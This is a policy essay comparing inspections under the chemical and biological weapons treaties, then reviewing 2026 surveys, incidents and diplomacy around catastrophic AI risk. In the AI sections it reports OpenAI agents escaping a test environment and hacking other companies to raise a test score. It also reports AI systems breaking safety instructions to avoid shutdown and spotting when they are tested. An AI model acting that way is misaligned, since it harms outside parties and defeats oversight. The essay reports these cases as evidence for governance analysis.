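Governments condemn chemical and biological weapons in almost the same terms, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of both in war. Today the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, can send inspectors into chemical plants in nearly every country. The treaty against biological weapons has no inspectors, although a disease could kill far more people than a gas.

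### The ban of 1972

In 1969 the American defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of his country's chemical and biological weapons. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* describes the review and President Nixon's decision on 25 November to renounce biological weapons, restrict research to defence and back a British draft treaty banning them. He gave up little of military value, because germs take days to make soldiers ill, the wind can blow them the wrong way, and an epidemic may spread to the attacker's own side. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons were potentially more useful to countries without nuclear weapons, which gave Washington another reason to want a ban.

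The Soviet Union insisted on one treaty for both kinds of weapon but dropped this demand in 1971. That December, the UN General Assembly commended the Biological Weapons Convention by 110 votes to none with one abstention, according to *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*. France abstained, partly because it thought the controls were inadequate.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and had to destroy any they held. They do not have to declare their laboratories or admit inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

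American officials knew that the convention's checks were weak. In 1973, *Memorandum From the Deputy Secretary of State (Rush)* called them "minimal" and argued that the amount of verification a treaty needs should depend on how useful the weapon is and how much harm a violation could do. That rule is sensible if both sides agree that the weapon is nearly useless.

The Soviet leadership did not agree. After signing the convention it greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. Some Soviet officials apparently believed that the Americans were cheating too. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and the United States, which suspected the truth, had no right to inspect the site. President Boris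 Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. The convention provided far less monitoring than the minimum in Coe and Vaynman's model.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

The discovery of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes persuaded many governments that the convention needed a way to check compliance. A group of experts reported that useful measures were available. Talks on a binding protocol began in 1995, according to the Arms Control Association. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had turned a 343-page text full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise.

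Under his draft, countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, accepted visits to some of them, and allowed investigations if another member accused them of cheating. Supporters wanted to make governments less confident of getting away with cheating, though they did not expect inspectors to find every hidden laboratory. Pearson, Dando and Sims recount in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that in July 2001 more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks supported the draft as the basis for a final decision.

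The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, then rejected the protocol. His main objection, in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), was that almost any sizeable biological facility could be used to make a weapon, and he put the number of such facilities in the United States alone in the thousands, if not the tens of thousands. Countries could declare only an almost random selection, and inspectors could visit only a random selection of those. Most visits would also go to the countries least likely to cheat, those with large biotechnology industries.

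A rough calculation supports him. In 1997 American officials expected inspectors to visit about 40 chemical plants a year, or one in five of the roughly 200 in the country that had to both file reports and accept inspections. With 10,000 biological sites, 40 visits a year would reach one in 250.

Mahley also argued that the visits could do harm. A drug factory's capacity reveals how large a market its owner expects, and the layout of its equipment may reveal why it is efficient. If the company hid too much during a visit, it might look guilty, and rivals could exploit the suspicion. The United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks. Declaring all of it would expose national secrets, but exempting part of it would let cheats in other countries use the same exemption to hide their work. He also doubted that the Senate would approve the text.

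Mahley's argument about numbers is stronger than his argument about secrets, since American chemical companies had already hosted international inspectors and believed they had protected their confidential information. But an inspectorate that catches few cheats may still deter some, and Mahley offered no specific alternative to the draft. Rissanen (2001), in *United States Rejects Protocol*, called his speech a double rejection because it ruled out both the draft and further work on any such protocol.

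The talks collapsed that summer. They might have failed anyway, because some delegations still wanted to abolish export controls on sensitive equipment, and one wanted to delete the text's references to commercial secrets. Within two months of Mahley's speech, someone began mailing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The attacks made biological terrorism a leading American fear, but the US government did not return to the protocol.

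### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

At first, a chemical weapons ban looked no easier to verify than a biological one. In 1972 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote "How could we monitor?" beside one proposal, according to another part of the State Department collection. Rush conceded a year later that nobody could verify such a ban with confidence.

Negotiators needed another twenty years. In that time Iraq used poison gas against Iran and its own Kurdish population, Ronald Reagan proposed a worldwide ban, and the Soviet Union dropped its old objection to foreign inspectors. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it took effect in April 1997. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it lets no country keep the weapons, and it opens American, Russian and Chinese factories to inspection on the same terms as everyone else's.

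The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals by how useful they are for weapons and how widely industry uses them. Brock (2000) set out the categories for Congress in *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*.

| Category | Example | What companies face |
|---|---|---|
| **Schedule 1**: little or no commercial use | Sarin, a nerve agent | Strictest reporting; inspection at least once a year above a set quantity |
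| **Schedule 2**: some commercial use, in modest quantities | Thiodiglycol, for ballpoint ink or mustard gas | Detailed reporting; inspections of up to 96 hours |
| **Schedule 3**: large commercial use | Phosphorus trichloride, for insecticides or sarin | Reporting; inspections of up to 24 hours |
| **Other organic chemicals** | Acetone, in nail polish remover | Short declaration; inspection possible |

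Companies declare what they make or use, and routine inspections check those declarations and look for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. Any member can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a place it suspects, whether or not that place has been declared.

"Managed access" protects trade secrets during these visits, as it does under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, provided the host government and the company can still show that the site complies. Brock interviewed the first seven American companies to be inspected, in 2000. One moved barrels of unrelated chemicals out of the production area. Another covered the labels on its pipes, and a third set every screen in its control room to show harmless information before the inspectors entered. Some wrote summaries of their production records because the raw figures would have revealed too much. Government escorts stayed with the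 inspectors throughout, and an FBI officer watched for spying.

The seven companies reported costs of between $6,000 and $107,000. The range was wide partly because they counted different things. None reported bad publicity. The group was small, however, and Brock warned that the drug industry might find inspections harder, since a competitor can learn a great deal from a single sample of a medicine.

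### The chemical industry and the Senate

FAS's *Industry, business support CWC* reports that American chemical companies helped design the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on inspections and confidential information, and tested them in seven full trial inspections at chemical plants. The trials let companies find problems while negotiators could still change the text.

By the time the Senate considered the treaty in 1997, the Chemical Manufacturers Association was one of its main advocates. Its president, Frederick Webber, testified at a hearing transcribed in FAS's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. He brought a letter of support from his board, which included executives of Dow, DuPont and Monsanto, and said that the association's members had a special responsibility to keep their products out of weapons. The companies also had commercial reasons to support the treaty. The United States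 already had the world's strictest controls on exporting weapons ingredients, and the treaty would bring other countries closer to them. As under the Montreal Protocol, countries that joined had to restrict trade with those that stayed out, so American exporters would suffer if the Senate rejected the treaty.

Opponents replied that a treaty could be good for large chemical companies and bad for the country. Steve Forbes, a magazine publisher, thought it would create a false sense of security, because people could make poison gas in a basement and the worst governments would cheat or refuse to join. Kathleen Bailey, from a national weapons laboratory, described a mock inspection at a rocket fuel plant in which samples collected outside the building revealed classified details of the fuel and how the plant made it. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official who would supervise inspections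 of companies, answered that escorts could control the sampling equipment. His answer did not fully address her point about an inspector who takes samples secretly.

Senators could learn little from opinion polls. Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman and an opponent of the treaty, said supporters had been citing approval of 73 or 83 per cent, whereas a poll that April found 31 per cent in favour and 60 per cent against. Few Americans had followed the subject, so the answers probably depended on how pollsters described the treaty.

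On 24 April the Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed, and attached 28 conditions. One protected American forces' use of tear gas in certain peacekeeping operations (Congressional Record, 1997). Another required the government to get a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection if the owner refused entry. A third barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside the United States, which answered part of Bailey's objection but weakened the inspections. Congress later let the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security.

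Industry's support did not guarantee approval, since more than a quarter of the Senate still voted no. But the treaty probably would not have reached 67 votes if the companies facing inspection had testified against it.

### Stockpiles destroyed, and the limits of inspection

*Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that only the United States and Russia admitted having chemical weapons before the treaty took effect, although intelligence agencies suspected about two dozen countries of having programmes. Eight countries eventually declared stockpiles totalling 72,304 tonnes. They have destroyed everything they declared, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the convention. A plant in Kentucky processed the last rocket, which was filled with sarin, on 7 July 2023. The OPCW had carried out its 3,000th inspection of the chemical industry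 by August 2015 (Diplomat Magazine, 2015).

The gap between eight declared stockpiles and two dozen suspected programmes may mean that intelligence agencies overestimated the number of programmes, that some countries quietly ended theirs, or that some lied. Syria certainly lied. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. OPCW investigators later concluded that Syrian government forces had continued to use chemical weapons.

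The government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and its successor let inspectors in. In April 2026, OPCW (2026) reported that more than 100 sites may have been involved in the old chemical weapons programme. Its staff had visited 20 of them since March 2025 and had received more than 50,000 pages of documents. The change of government, rather than the treaty's powers, gave them this access.

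No country is known to have requested a challenge inspection. Britain did not ask for one even after it accused Russia of poisoning a former spy with a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018. Requesting a challenge inspection, like requesting a special inspection by the IAEA, is a public accusation, and the accuser risks revealing its intelligence sources and finding nothing. The suspect has up to several days to clean up while inspectors travel and negotiate access. The procedure may still deter some cheating, but nobody knows how it would work against a government determined to obstruct it.

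### The biological talks in 2026

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. Any one member can block the group's decisions. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", even though the United States had ended the earlier talks. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* found almost no substance in the offer. American officials held a meeting about it in Geneva that December, but mostly discussed other uses of AI. The same month, Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting.

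By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates their progress, because members can withdraw their agreement to any part until they adopt the whole. Iran and Russia have objected most often, and the United States has questioned references to "legally binding" verification. An Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference warned that the process could collapse without a deal.

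The draft would not create an inspectorate even if members agreed to all of it. It would set up bodies to advise on science and to help poorer countries, and another working group to discuss how members might verify the ban. The final session runs from 7 to 11 December, and a conference in 2027 will decide what to do with the report. The chairman has warned members that AI can now help design new viruses, but they are still divided mainly over export controls and binding checks, as they were in 2001.

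### Why only one of them got inspectors

Ease of detection explains the difference better than fear does, since governments had at least as much reason to fear disease as gas. A chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material, and the ingredients are so toxic and corrosive that the plants need recognisable equipment. An undeclared plant with that equipment is suspicious in itself. Microbes multiply, so a country can destroy its biological stock and regrow it from a few vials, using equipment that also makes vaccines or beer.

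This also affected what industry would accept. The main American associations of drug and biotechnology companies supported the chemical treaty, so they did not object to inspectors on principle. But that treaty covered a limited list of chemicals, most of which had little to do with the companies' most valuable secrets. A biological protocol would have given inspectors access to the cultures and production methods their businesses depended on.

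Low military value helped to make both bans possible but cannot explain why only one has inspectors. By 1973 Rush thought American chemical weapons had "limited utility", because Congress restricted their movement at home and allies did not want them. In 1972 the low value of biological weapons may have discouraged negotiators from insisting on checks. Twenty years later, after the Soviet deception, negotiators had learned not to rely on a shared judgement that a weapon was useless.

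Like chemical production, training frontier AI takes large facilities that are hard to hide. But anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it, much as a laboratory can regrow a microbe. AI also differs from both weapons in that no great power has concluded it has little military use, which makes agreement harder.

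## What experts, AI companies and the public believe about catastrophic AI risk

Governments banned poison gas after it had killed soldiers in large numbers, but nobody has yet seen an AI catastrophe, so belief in the risk of one rests on forecasts, laboratory tests and a few alarming incidents in 2026. Many researchers already took the danger seriously in 2023. Since then, the biggest change has been in what AI companies and their employees say in public and ask governments to do, while American poll results have hardly changed.

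### Surveys and forecasts

In 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement didn't estimate the probability of extinction or propose an institution. Scher and colleagues quote it in full.

A survey of 2,778 AI researchers that year did collect probabilities, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Of these researchers, 1,321 answered a question about the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, so a minority must have given very high figures.

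The answer depends heavily on who is asked. In the same study, the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a similar question before the event began, and their average answer was 50.5 per cent. People who choose to attend such an event are presumably more worried than most.

A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed a wider range of experts. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The study ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. They came from 37 countries and included policy advisers as well as AI researchers, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026).

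For 18 of the 24 risks they considered, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10 per cent or more if governments and companies carried on as they were. The figure was 21.5 per cent for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons, and 16.6 per cent for competition between developers or states. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent even assuming people took practical precautions.

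These figures sound much worse than those from 2023, but the study set a low threshold for "catastrophe": more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. COVID-19 and the 2007–2008 financial crisis would both qualify several times over. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, and that small changes to them could move some risks above or below 10 per cent.

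The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of AI experts. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the round held between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the world's population, or over 800 million people, died within five years. They considered one scenario in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by then.

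| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow AI progress** | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| **Rapid AI progress** | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The two studies are compatible, since one counts disasters some 800 times as deadly as the other's minimum. But they could give a minister very different impressions of what "experts" believe, because a treaty campaigner can truthfully quote 21.5 per cent within five years and an opponent less than a tenth of 1 per cent.

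Some forecasters kept their estimates low because they expected smaller disasters to push governments into protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Those estimates therefore depend partly on governments acting, so a leader who used them as a reason to do nothing would weaken the case for them.

The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 per cent among experts, 70 per cent among "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of accurate prediction) and 35 per cent among the public.

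It is hard to tell whether experts have become more worried since 2023, because these surveys asked different people about different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel should eventually show a trend. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the panel's previous round was the first to revisit an earlier question, about AI's overall effect on society by 2040. The figures in the table also predate the main incidents of the summer.

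### Two scientific assessments

More than 100 experts wrote the International AI Safety Report published in February 2026, with advice from people nominated by over 30 countries. In a commentary, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), BISI expected the report's findings about the widening gap between AI's capabilities and the available safeguards to increase pressure for international coordination.

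The UN General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members include two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian, all serving in a personal capacity. In its first report, in July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns that the gap between AI's abilities and people's methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The panel finds no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, so good test results may be misleading.

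The panel gives no probability of catastrophe and says that how much AI could help terrorists or other non-state groups create a pandemic remains poorly understood. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late for action to be useful. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said in a statement released by the United Nations (2026) that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His statement is about what scientists don't know, and a government could accept it and respond by funding more research.

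At the launch, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). Governments do now know what scientists think, but none has endorsed the panel's findings, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries. The panel's mandate also excludes military AI, so its report cannot help governments judge the military competition that makes them reluctant to accept limits.

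The panel is not allowed to prescribe policy either. It says rapid, coordinated action on shared standards could prevent a race to the bottom, and it calls a UN platform for continuous discussion "one promising option". Scientists from the leading AI powers can all agree to these statements without endorsing inspections.

### The incidents of 2026 and the companies' warnings

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies: Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. The damage was far from catastrophic, but the agents had pursued a goal outside the laboratory by means nobody had authorised, which is roughly what researchers had warned about.

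The breach affected at least one important sceptic of slowing down, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes him as a leading proponent of faster AI development. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to adapt.

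A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported the first signatures, and Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, along with OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. In the central sentence, which SmarterX quotes, they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

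The signatories asked for the means to slow down, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. Those means would presumably include ways for states to check one another's compliance, which players in an assurance game lack. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the statement. In its endorsement, quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI expects the world to need slower progress only "at some point in the future".

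Public attention came in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on the 7th and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". His post had more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control.

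Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, had already given a similar estimate, putting the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, and Elon Musk had gone as high as 20 per cent. In 2025 Amodei gave a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. These people volunteered their views, so their estimates are weak evidence of what most researchers think, but they show that some of those competing to build advanced AI have believed for years that it could end in disaster.

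In Fortune (2026), Coxon also says that people at Anthropic understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they think no rival will be as responsible. Similarly, Scher and colleagues report that Musk apparently joined the race because he believed it would happen without him.

Belief in catastrophic risk has therefore not been enough to stop the people who hold it most strongly and know the technology best from developing it. In the race models, a player that fears disaster also goes ahead if it expects its rival to do so regardless. The example also gives some support to the popular view, because such people may accept a binding agreement that restrains their competitors too. Asking a government for help with pacing makes sense for them, since no company can arrange it alone.

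Fear of a rival country complicates this. Willison notes that, shortly before the employees' statement, Amodei had again warned that authoritarian governments might build AI "more powerful than those built by the US". Amodei can want both an American lead and an international agreement without contradiction, but a Chinese official who read the warning and the statement might suspect that "pacing" was a way to preserve that lead. Soviet advisers similarly suspected that any international atomic authority would in practice be American.

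### Scientists ask for an international body

In September 2025, over 200 people called for an international agreement on "red lines" that AI must not cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports that the signatories included ten Nobel laureates and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but none of those companies' chief executives. Senior Chinese scientists also signed, including a former president of the technology company Baidu and the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The statement didn't specify the red lines. An earlier statement, signed by many of the same people, proposed banning AI systems from copying themselves without permission, seeking power or carrying out cyberattacks on their own.

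On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, made a narrower and more practical proposal in an open letter, which CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* summarises. They want an international body to set standards for containing AI systems capable of serious cyberattacks, and to keep a register of significant security incidents that would eventually become public. Developers would at first keep such models physically disconnected from outside networks and accept independent oversight.

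This letter came closer than the others to proposing an international AI agency. Like the 1986 conventions after Chernobyl, it was a direct response to what had just gone wrong. A body that sets containment standards might be easier to create because it would not decide how capable AI may become, so states could support it without believing that AI threatens human survival.

The scientists also said that voluntary commitments by industry were not enough. A month earlier, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed an accord with the White House that contained safety commitments but no formal means of enforcing them. The companies had asked for help with pacing in July, but by the autumn they had accepted only rules they could break without legal penalty.

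### The sceptics

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award in computing with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October letter. He argues that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures, not signs of a threat to humanity's existence. He is right that better containment could have stopped OpenAI's agents from escaping their test environment, but that does not explain why they tried to get out. His argument is also no reason to oppose containment standards, since regulators can require safe engineering without believing that a technology could end civilisation, as they do for aircraft.

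Other experts doubt the timetable more than the danger. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel fell far short of AI company heads' claims of imminent superintelligence. The experts also disagreed widely with one another. If those slower forecasts are right, governments have more time to negotiate and less reason to hurry. However, forecasters have underestimated AI before. The UN panel notes that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad significantly earlier than many experts had predicted.

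Other critics question the companies' motives. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls warnings from companies like Anthropic "regulatory capture", as a reporter explained on PBS in September. Established companies can benefit from rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Axios reports that some people saw Hubinger's comments as fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion.

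The theory that these warnings are marketing explains some of them better than others. Telling investors that a company has no plan for controlling its future product probably doesn't help it sell shares. Hinton left Google to speak freely, Coxon attacked both of his former employers, and most of the scientists on the UN panel have no AI company to promote. Sacks's charge is more serious as an argument about who should write the rules. But a company can profit from a warning that is also true, as DuPont expected to when it gave up CFCs.

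The size of Coxon's audience doesn't show that he was right, either. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares his post with a nearly identical one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon may have set off an "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for when a claim comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, but belief in them may fade when people start talking about something else.

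### What Americans think

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and they thought so before the July breach. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63 per cent in February 2026, and YouGov (2026) put it at 71 per cent in early May. In September it was 64 per cent in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

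These polls show no jump in worry after the breach, and worry may even have fallen slightly. In February, 16 per cent said they were not sure, and 75 per cent of the rest said "too quickly". In September almost everyone gave an opinion. The pollsters and their wording differed, so a small change in either direction may not be real. The summer's events had a much more visible effect on companies and politicians than on the general public.

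Democrats and Republicans may be moving apart. YouGov's poll at the end of May found that 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By September, a different pollster found that about three-quarters of Democrats thought so but only about half of Republicans. Trump had meanwhile resisted a slowdown on the grounds that China would gain from it, and some Republicans may have followed his lead. If the gap is real, and not a result of comparing different pollsters, it would make a treaty harder to get through the Senate.

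People also have many reasons unrelated to catastrophe for wanting slower AI progress. In March, seven in ten expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Lichtenberg cites polls in which 77 per cent worried that data centres would raise electricity prices and at least 71 per cent opposed having one built nearby, a larger share than oppose a nuclear plant. Opinion turned against data centres in February and March, months before Coxon resigned.

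Voters with these worries could help pass strict rules at home, but they have less reason to support an international agency. Someone who opposes a data centre because of their electricity bill will be satisfied if the company builds it in another country, which would not reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans also want the government to make it a priority to keep AI under human control. That is an overwhelming majority by the standard Graham drew from polls on arms control. As many want the government to prioritize protecting workers, while slightly fewer than half consider competing with China highly important.

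But Graham counted support for policies, and "human control" is a goal. The question didn't mention an international body, inspectors in American data centres or any cost. Support for a particular institution could be much lower, as it was for control of the atomic bomb after 1945. In a Fox News poll, 63 per cent of respondents doubted that even the federal government could regulate AI properly, a figure that has hardly changed since 2023.

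Most American voters favored caution on AI even when a pollster mentioned a rival. In December 2025, another Fox News poll asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully to manage its risks and developing it rapidly "to stay ahead of countries like China". Eight in ten chose the careful approach (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

That result is encouraging for supporters of an agreement, but the question did not say what China would do. When pollsters asked Americans about nuclear testing in the 1950s, the answers depended heavily on what the Soviet Union would do. A better poll would ask three random groups whether the United States should slow down, telling the first nothing about China, the second that China will not slow down, and the third that China has agreed to slow down under inspection. The difference between the second and third groups' answers would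 show how much an international agreement adds to support for restraint.

All these polls are American. An agreement would also need China's consent, and the Communist Party's leaders would decide that whatever the public thought. The Chinese scientists who signed the call for red lines are evidence that some well-placed experts in China share the concern, but they cannot commit their government.

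### How closely belief leads to a demand for binding rules

Of the three groups, the AI companies have changed their position most, though their leaders' requests to government have changed more than their estimates of the risk. In 2025 senior employees signed the call for red lines, but their chief executives did not. A year later Amodei signed the employees' statement, two companies officially endorsed it, and heads of frontier AI companies were asking for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Scientists' demands have also become more specific. In 2023 they asked for the risk to be made a general priority, and in October 2026 they asked for a body with defined tasks. There is no clear sign that public opinion has changed since the spring.

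Belief in catastrophic AI risk is only weakly linked to demand for binding international rules in all three groups, for different reasons. Company leaders think the risk is high, but they would bear much of the burden of binding rules and have so far accepted only voluntary ones. Scientists have less to lose and ask for more, though their latest proposal would do little to limit the AI race itself. The public wants AI under control but has not yet had to choose between a treaty and a national law.

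Politicians can also separate the two. Lichtenberg reports that within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, a former Treasury minister in Britain called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill to pause AI development, though an American law would not bind China. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", which is compatible with his statement a year earlier that Congress's approach to AI should "counter excessive foreign regulation".

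## The 2026 call for an international AI institution and the great powers' answers

Over the summer of 2026, scientists and AI companies asked governments to act together on AI. On 21 September, Norway and Finland published a short statement in which the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, joined by the European Commission, raised the idea of an international AI institution. Neither the United States nor China signed it. By the end of November, the two countries had reached a few understandings with each other about AI, but none creates an agency, and neither government has described any as legally binding.

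### What the Call asks for

The statement, which Finland's president published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to the summer's incidents, in which AI systems bypassed safeguards and entered other people's computers. It doesn't mention human extinction or give any probabilities, so a leader who worried only about cyberattacks could sign it.

The signatories ask companies to adopt transparent safety procedures, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region get the expertise they need. They also ask UN members to build on existing bodies and "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold.

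Setting standards would require the least of states. "Enable verification" could mean anything from publishing good ways to test a model to sending inspectors into data centres. Convening states at a threshold is more unusual. Governments would agree now only to meet when a very dangerous model appeared, and could decide then what to do about it. The institution could call the meeting but not make anyone stop.

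The three tasks depend on one another. States can't call a meeting when a model crosses a threshold unless they have agreed how to measure its abilities, and the measurement is worth little if they have to take a rival's word for it. If a leading power accepted the meetings but refused verification, the others would learn of its dangerous models only when it chose to tell them.

The wording commits nobody to much. The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing, which only governments can impose, and did not promise any laws. They also agreed only to "explore creating" an institution, whereas in January 1946 the UN General Assembly unanimously set up a commission to negotiate atomic control. The vagueness was probably deliberate, and it may have been sensible, because a detailed plan would probably have attracted fewer countries. Two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped,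 20 countries endorsed at least considering an institution with some role in verification.

### Who signed and who did not

The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, possibly because both Finland's president and its prime minister signed. The most important countries that did not sign were the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. Russia did not sign either, so the Call began without any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The Call remains open to other leaders.

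Most of these countries would gain much from an agency and give up little. What American and Chinese companies build affects them, but they have little say in it, and few have a frontier AI company of their own to restrain. Their signatures show that many leaders are worried, but are weak evidence that worried leaders will accept limits on themselves.

The signatories could try to go ahead alone. When the United States began planning the IAEA without the Soviet Union, the Soviets soon joined the talks, but the United States had reactors and uranium to offer. The Call's supporters have less to bargain with, but the European Union is a market of about 450 million people, and a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that chipmakers need for the most advanced chips. Together the supporters could require any model sold in their countries to meet common standards, whoever built it. They could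 not send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre, so without the two leading powers they could create a body to set standards but not one to inspect frontier AI.

Britain and France had not necessarily rejected the idea. In the week the Call appeared, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker his own global AI agreement, and France had arranged for the Security Council to discuss AI two days later.

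### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

The Council had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, but this time the heads of leading AI companies came to ask for controls. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the members, "We could lose control of the future to AI," according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, called the dangers "real and imminent" and said no member could contain them alone, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

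Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the most specific requests (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). He asked for agreements that nobody would use AI to make biological weapons, and wanted countries to test models against the same standards, improve their methods of evaluation and verification, and tell one another about serious incidents. Governments could easily accept the agreements on biological weapons, because the Biological Weapons Convention already bans the weapons themselves. But that convention has no inspectors, and a promise about AI would be just as hard to check. None of these requests would give an international body the power to stop Anthropic from training a model.

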